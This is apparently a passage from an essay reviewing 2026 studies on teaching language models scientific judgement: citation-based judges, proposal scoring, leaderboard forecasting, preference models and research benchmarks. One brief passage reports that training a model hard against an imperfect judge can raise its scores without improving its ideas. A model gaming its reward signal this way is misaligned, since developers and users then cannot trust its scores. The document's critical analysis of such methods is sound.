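None of them rewards ambition directly, though some might encourage it as a side effect.

### How citations can train a judge

Jingqi Tong and colleagues used citations in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, first released in March 2026. Their method has three steps:

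1. They paired papers from the same subfield and period. One paper in each pair had at least 8 more citations than the other, and the gap was at least 30% of the higher count. This produced 720,341 pairs, about a tenth of them in computer science and most of the rest in physics.
2. A language model read both titles, abstracts and dates, reasoned about them, and predicted which paper had more citations. It earned a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. After training, this model became the judge.
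3. A second model read a highly cited paper from 2025 and wrote several follow-up ideas. The judge compared every idea with every other, and each idea's reward was the share of its comparisons that it won. An idea that beat two of its three rivals, for example, earned 2/3.

The second model is not trained to reproduce real follow-up papers, so the method goes beyond imitation. The table shows the accuracy of the larger of the team's two main judges, a 30-billion-parameter model. The two papers are shown in both orders, and an answer counts as correct only if the judge picks the right paper each time, so random guessing would score 25%.

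| Which paper has more... | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Citations, all fields | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Citations, computer science | 73.4% | 83.5% |
| Citations, papers from 2025 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Favourable ICLR reviews | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Online attention | 78.1% | 86.3% |

The training pairs came from papers published up to 2024, so the judge learned something that still held a year later. A version trained only on computer science also improved in physics, from 64.4% to 70.9%.

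Author and topic don't explain all of the judge's improvement. To check whether it had only learned which topics famous laboratories work on, the team built 541 pairs in which both papers were linked to the same computer scientist, and 245 pairs on closely matched topics. Training still raised accuracy on these pairs by 8.3 to 11.8 percentage points.

Special training may not be necessary for machine learning. Without it, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 87.5% on the computer science pairs, more than the trained judge. The trained judge was ahead overall only because it did better in other fields. The test was also fairly easy, since one paper in each pair had at least twice as many citations as the other.

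### Whether the judge improved the ideas

Tong and colleagues tested the second model by having three other language models vote on which of two ideas had more potential impact. Ideas from the trained 30-billion-parameter model beat those from its untrained version 81.5% of the time. For starting papers from after the training period, the figure was 83.0%.

Much of this improvement did not depend on citations. The team repeated the training with an ordinary language model, not trained on citation pairs, as the judge, and the resulting model still won 73.0% and 70.5% of its comparisons. Citations therefore added 8.5 and 12.5 points, and the rest of the improvement came from training the model to produce output that another model rates highly.

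The trained model also competed against GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Its average win rate rose from 30.3% before training to 54.2% afterwards, but the same three models were also the voters, and nobody carried out the ideas to see whether they worked. Ai2's *Can we trust LLMs to judge whether a research idea is novel?* (2026) reports that small changes in the setup can produce very different verdicts from language models, so these win rates may depend on how the voting was set up.

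In one published example, the trained model started from a paper on whether reinforcement learning can take a language model beyond what it already does. It proposed a training bonus for promising attempts that depart from that language model's usual behaviour. The idea is sensible, but it adds a term to an existing training method, as the invented chart team did. We can't tell from one example what the trained model's ideas are usually like.

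### Rewarding ideas that anticipate later papers

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models*, scored research proposals by how well they matched papers published later. A language model received a research question and some earlier papers, and wrote a proposal. A program found the ten most similar papers from the next year's main machine learning conferences, and another language model rated how well each one matched the proposal. The highest rating became the proposal's score.

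The team used the score to measure progress but not as a direct reward. They took conference papers from 2024 and had a language model turn each one into the proposal its authors might have written beforehand. The model also wrote out reasoning that led from the cited papers to the idea. Smaller models were then trained on these examples. This is still imitation, and the reasoning is a plausible reconstruction that omits the real history of failed attempts.

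Training on proposals together with reasoning raised a 14-billion-parameter model's average score from 63.0 to 69.7. Most of that gain depended on the reasoning, because training on the proposals alone raised the score to only 65.1. Graduate students with reviewing experience compared 60 of the trained model's proposals with proposals derived from published papers. Each side won 25 comparisons, and 10 were ties. That is a good result for a small model, although the students compared only written plans.

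The research question contributed most to the model's score. Before training, the model scored 62.6 when it was given only the question and 51.3 when it was given only the earlier papers. Each question came from a real paper, so a researcher had already chosen the problem, and training could mainly improve the approach. IdeaTaste found that the approach is where models are weakest compared with researchers.

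Scoring proposals by their best match also favours crowded topics, because a proposal on a subject with 500 papers next year has many more chances of a close match than one on a subject with 5. A proposal that people take up only after a decade would also score badly. Wang and colleagues built two of the trained model's proposals, and both succeeded. One was a prompting strategy that improved accuracy on a mathematics benchmark by 4.17%, and the other was a better way to merge models. Both are useful, but they are the kind of modest improvement that the original argument predicts.

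### Predicting which idea will score higher

Experimental results are a more objective signal than citations. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) collected 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards in natural language processing. They removed the results from each idea's description and had a model predict which idea had scored higher on a particular benchmark.

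An 8-billion-parameter model reached 77.1% after training on the pairs, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5 without such training. A version that also explained its predictions reached 71.35%. The ability partly carried over to leaderboards outside language processing.

A judge like this could save a lot of computing time by picking the best few of several hundred proposed methods. But it was tested only on pairs of ideas roughly one, two or three standard deviations apart on their leaderboard, so it could be much less accurate on the small gains that are typical.

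Its larger limitation is that every idea needs a score on the same benchmark. The judge could compare two ways of cropping charts, but it couldn't compare a cropping method with a study of why systems misread charts. If developers used it to reward a model's proposals, they would train the model to write papers about improving benchmark scores, regardless of how common such papers are in its pretraining text. Those papers might be better than the ones in the existing literature, which would be enough for Donoho's kind of collective search.

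### Learning one person's taste

In *TIGER*, Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) had two doctoral students and three language models each rate 2,000 research ideas. For each rater, they trained one model to predict that rater's ratings and a second to write ideas that the first would rate highly. They rewrote every idea in neutral language before scoring it, so that persuasive wording could not raise the score, and subtracted points for faults such as repeating existing work.

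The students then compared the trained models' ideas with GPT-4.1's. They preferred the trained models' ideas in 19 of 30 cases and in 17 of another 30. A total of 36 out of 60 could easily happen by chance.

The models that predicted ratings gave a clearer result. A model trained on the first student's ratings correctly ordered 74.6% of the second student's pairs. A model trained on ratings from Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly ordered only 45.8% of them, although it predicted a Gemini model's preferences 91.3% of the time. In this small sample, language models agreed with one another about which ideas were good much more than they agreed with people. That makes the win rates reported by Tong and colleagues weaker evidence, because they came entirely from language models.

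Training a model on one researcher's taste could make its choices more or less ambitious, depending on the researcher. In *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked seven quantum researchers to compare research directions, and some had opposite preferences about the same pair. Citation counts combine such preferences into a single measure. A reward based on a field's overall preference will usually count against an unusual direction that only a tenth of the field would back.

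### Popularity and ambition

The main objection to learning from citations and later papers is that they reflect what a field already values, so a model could learn to propose popular work that may be no more ambitious than typical work. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, add that citation counts reflect visibility, prestige and personal networks more than quality.

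The citation judge's results are consistent with this objection. The judge became better at predicting conference reviews and online attention without training on either. Tong and colleagues take this as evidence of transferable judgement, but the judge would also improve this way if it had learned what is fashionable, since fashion affects citations, reviews and online attention. The team's checks on authors and topics make prestige a less likely explanation, but they can't separate lasting importance from popularity.

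Comparing ideas in pairs also ignores how large each win is. Suppose a safe project reliably gets 20 citations, while an ambitious one has a 10% chance of getting 1,000 and otherwise gets none. The ambitious project averages 100 citations, five times as many, but it loses nine comparisons out of ten. A judge rewarded for predicting the winner should therefore pick the safe project every time. A second model trained on the judge's verdicts would learn to avoid the ambitious one.

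This effect may be weaker in practice. The judge learned from finished papers, whose abstracts usually report that the method worked, so it may treat a promised breakthrough as if it had already happened. In that case, training would favour ideas that sound ambitious, whether or not they could succeed.

The best reply to the objection is that an imperfect signal can still help. In the earlier example, choosing the most valuable of ten proposals more than tripled the average value, and a much worse judge would also have improved it. Suppose the quality of a model's proposals follows a bell curve, and a judge's scores have a correlation of 0.3 with quality. The highest-scoring of ten proposals will on average be 0.46 standard deviations above the mean, which is better than about two-thirds of proposals. Highly cited papers are presumably better than average in some respects, so a model trained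 to resemble them should do better than one that imitates all papers equally.

This reply is right about quality, but it doesn't show that ambition improves. Selection improves only the qualities that correlate with the signal used to select. If citations were uncorrelated with ambition, the chosen ideas would be as ambitious as before, and if the correlation were negative, they would be less ambitious. Gu and colleagues also warn that training a model hard against an imperfect judge can raise its scores without improving its ideas.

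The blind count of benchmark-improvement ideas suggested earlier would also work on Tong and colleagues' ideas from the same model before and after training, which were based on the same starting papers. If the share of benchmark improvements fell after training, the model would have learned something from citations other than the field's most common habit.

### Judging proposals before anyone carries them out

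TASTE, which Anthropic announced in August 2026, tests judgement on proposals that have no citations or results. Baig and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 to write 135 proposals for AI safety research. Ten researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. The benchmark keeps 92 comparisons in which one researcher was very confident and scored the two proposals at least 2 points apart on a 5-point scale.

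Other researchers agreed with these choices an estimated 77% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 agreed 48% of the time with low reasoning effort and 60% with maximum effort. Every other model scored within the range expected from guessing. The test had only 92 comparisons, so the 95% confidence interval for Fable 5's best score runs from about 50% to 70%. The real uncertainty is larger because some proposals appear in up to ten pairs. The test did not include newer models such as Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

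Models made some of the errors because they gave too much credit to proposals that closely answered the original request, although they were instructed not to. When the team hid the request, accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same request. Post-training rewards models for following requests, so it may have taught them this habit and made them worse judges of research.

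A reader commenting on Baig and colleagues' announcement calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and suspected that neither they nor the models had enough time to form a considered opinion. If so, 77% would be a poor estimate of how well experts can judge, and a model could lose points for answers that are better than the benchmark's labels.

On the citation test, GPT-5.4 picked the more cited paper in 81.6% of pairs across all fields, while the later GPT-5.6 Sol did no better than guessing on TASTE. The tests differ in subject and difficulty, but a published abstract also includes results, which a proposal can't. A judge trained on published papers may therefore be much less useful for choosing what research to do next. Running the citation-trained judge on TASTE would show how much of its skill carries over to proposals.

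Models also have room to improve on two other tests. In *The Tasteful Agent* (2026), models chose between ways to continue long research and engineering tasks, and the best, GPT-5.6 Sol, chose correctly in both orders of the options 59.7% of the time. Trehan and Chopra gave eight models the results of a recent machine learning paper and two possible next directions, one of them recommended by the paper's authors. The models consistently chose the recommended direction in 45.0% to 67.5% of cases. But people in a small pilot study chose it only 61% of the time, so disagreeing with the authors is not necessarily poor judgement.

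### Solving problems that people have named

Mathematics gives the clearest evidence that models can go beyond the papers they were trained on. In 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry. Nobody had disproved it before, so the model could not have copied the disproof. Baig and colleagues cite this result as an example of progress in fields with clear measures of success.

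Developers train models on mathematics by rewarding answers that a program can check. Tong and colleagues credit this training with large gains in mathematical reasoning. A correct argument earns the reward even if no paper contains anything like it. The OpenAI model also learned from papers, so we can't tell from its success how much each kind of training contributed. But its success shows that a model trained partly on ordinary papers can produce an extraordinary result.

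But the model did not have to find the problem, because mathematicians had already stated the conjecture precisely and agreed that it was important. The statement also determined what would count as an answer. Thomas Wolf similarly distinguished playing a brilliant move in Go from inventing the game. To test how well a model chooses problems in mathematics, someone could ask it for new conjectures and see which ones mathematicians decide to work on.

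In political science, *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) tested models separately on choosing research questions and designing studies. It compared them with the published work of Jim Snyder, a leading scholar of political economy, and found that the newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to choose better questions. According to *测试揭示 AI 科研能力分化* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report on the test, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra won 93% of the comparisons on study design, but no OpenAI model won more than half of those on choice of question. Only Anthropic's Fable 5.1 clearly beat Snyder at choosing questions.

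Snyder is a demanding standard, so losing to him doesn't make a model's questions bad. But the models were compared with his work on both abilities, and they improved much faster at design. TasteVal found rapid progress on a similar skill in machine learning. Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that leading models' efficiency at choosing experiments on a fixed problem has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Developers can reward results on a fixed problem, whereas the value of a question may take years to become clear. Fable 5.1's result suggests that the gap is not permanent.

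### Choosing for themselves

In rTaste, six recent models chose their own questions and proposed experiments based on a new paper. Kanke reports that 66% of the experiments built on the paper, 24% checked one of its claims, and 5% opened a new direction. Separately, each model saw only the paper and listed ten follow-up experiments, and 44% of the proposed experiments matched one on these lists. The models also ranked their own proposals, but there was no evidence that their top-ranked proposal was better than the one they wrote first.

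However, the models differed a lot. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol proposed two-thirds of the experiments that went beyond the paper in non-obvious ways. Their share of such experiments was 48 percentage points higher than that of Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5. All four models have presumably learned from much the same scientific literature, so the papers alone are unlikely to explain such a large gap. Differences in training could explain it, but the companies don't publish enough to say which ones. The reviewers were again language models, but all three put the same two models ahead.

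*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which agents had to make choices throughout a project. The agents had six days to work on questions from two unpublished papers. The researchers who wrote those papers graded the results 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. The agents ran hundreds of experiments and fixed nearly every technical fault without help, so engineering does not explain the low grades.

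As in the mathematical case, people supplied the questions, but these questions lacked the clear test of success that a conjecture has. One was how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model have changed. The agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this a "'proof by example' fallacy". A proof checker would have rejected such an argument, and training on checked proofs would have discouraged it.

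The two agents were ambitious at first. Their initial hypotheses resembled those of the human researchers, and they began with the boldest ones. But they dropped these ideas after weak tests, and both had abandoned their most ambitious goals within ten hours. One had planned about 42 hours of exploration but stopped after 5, and both finished with more than half of their model-use budget unspent.

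These are only two papers. The graders had their own answers to the same questions and knew that an AI had written the papers. A repeat of one project with a different model and software failed in much the same way. The agents in the main experiment used Opus 4.8, which later models have overtaken.

The study also suggests a possible new reward for training, the verdicts of an AI reviewer. The agents asked such a reviewer to assess their drafts, and it never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. It found many of the faults that the human experts later raised, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing direction. If the reviewer can recognise good research, developers could use it to train agents on open-ended questions. However, Kirgis and colleagues point out that both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just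 as accurate. Giving the reviewer a mix of the agents' drafts and the human papers on the same questions would show whether it can tell them apart.
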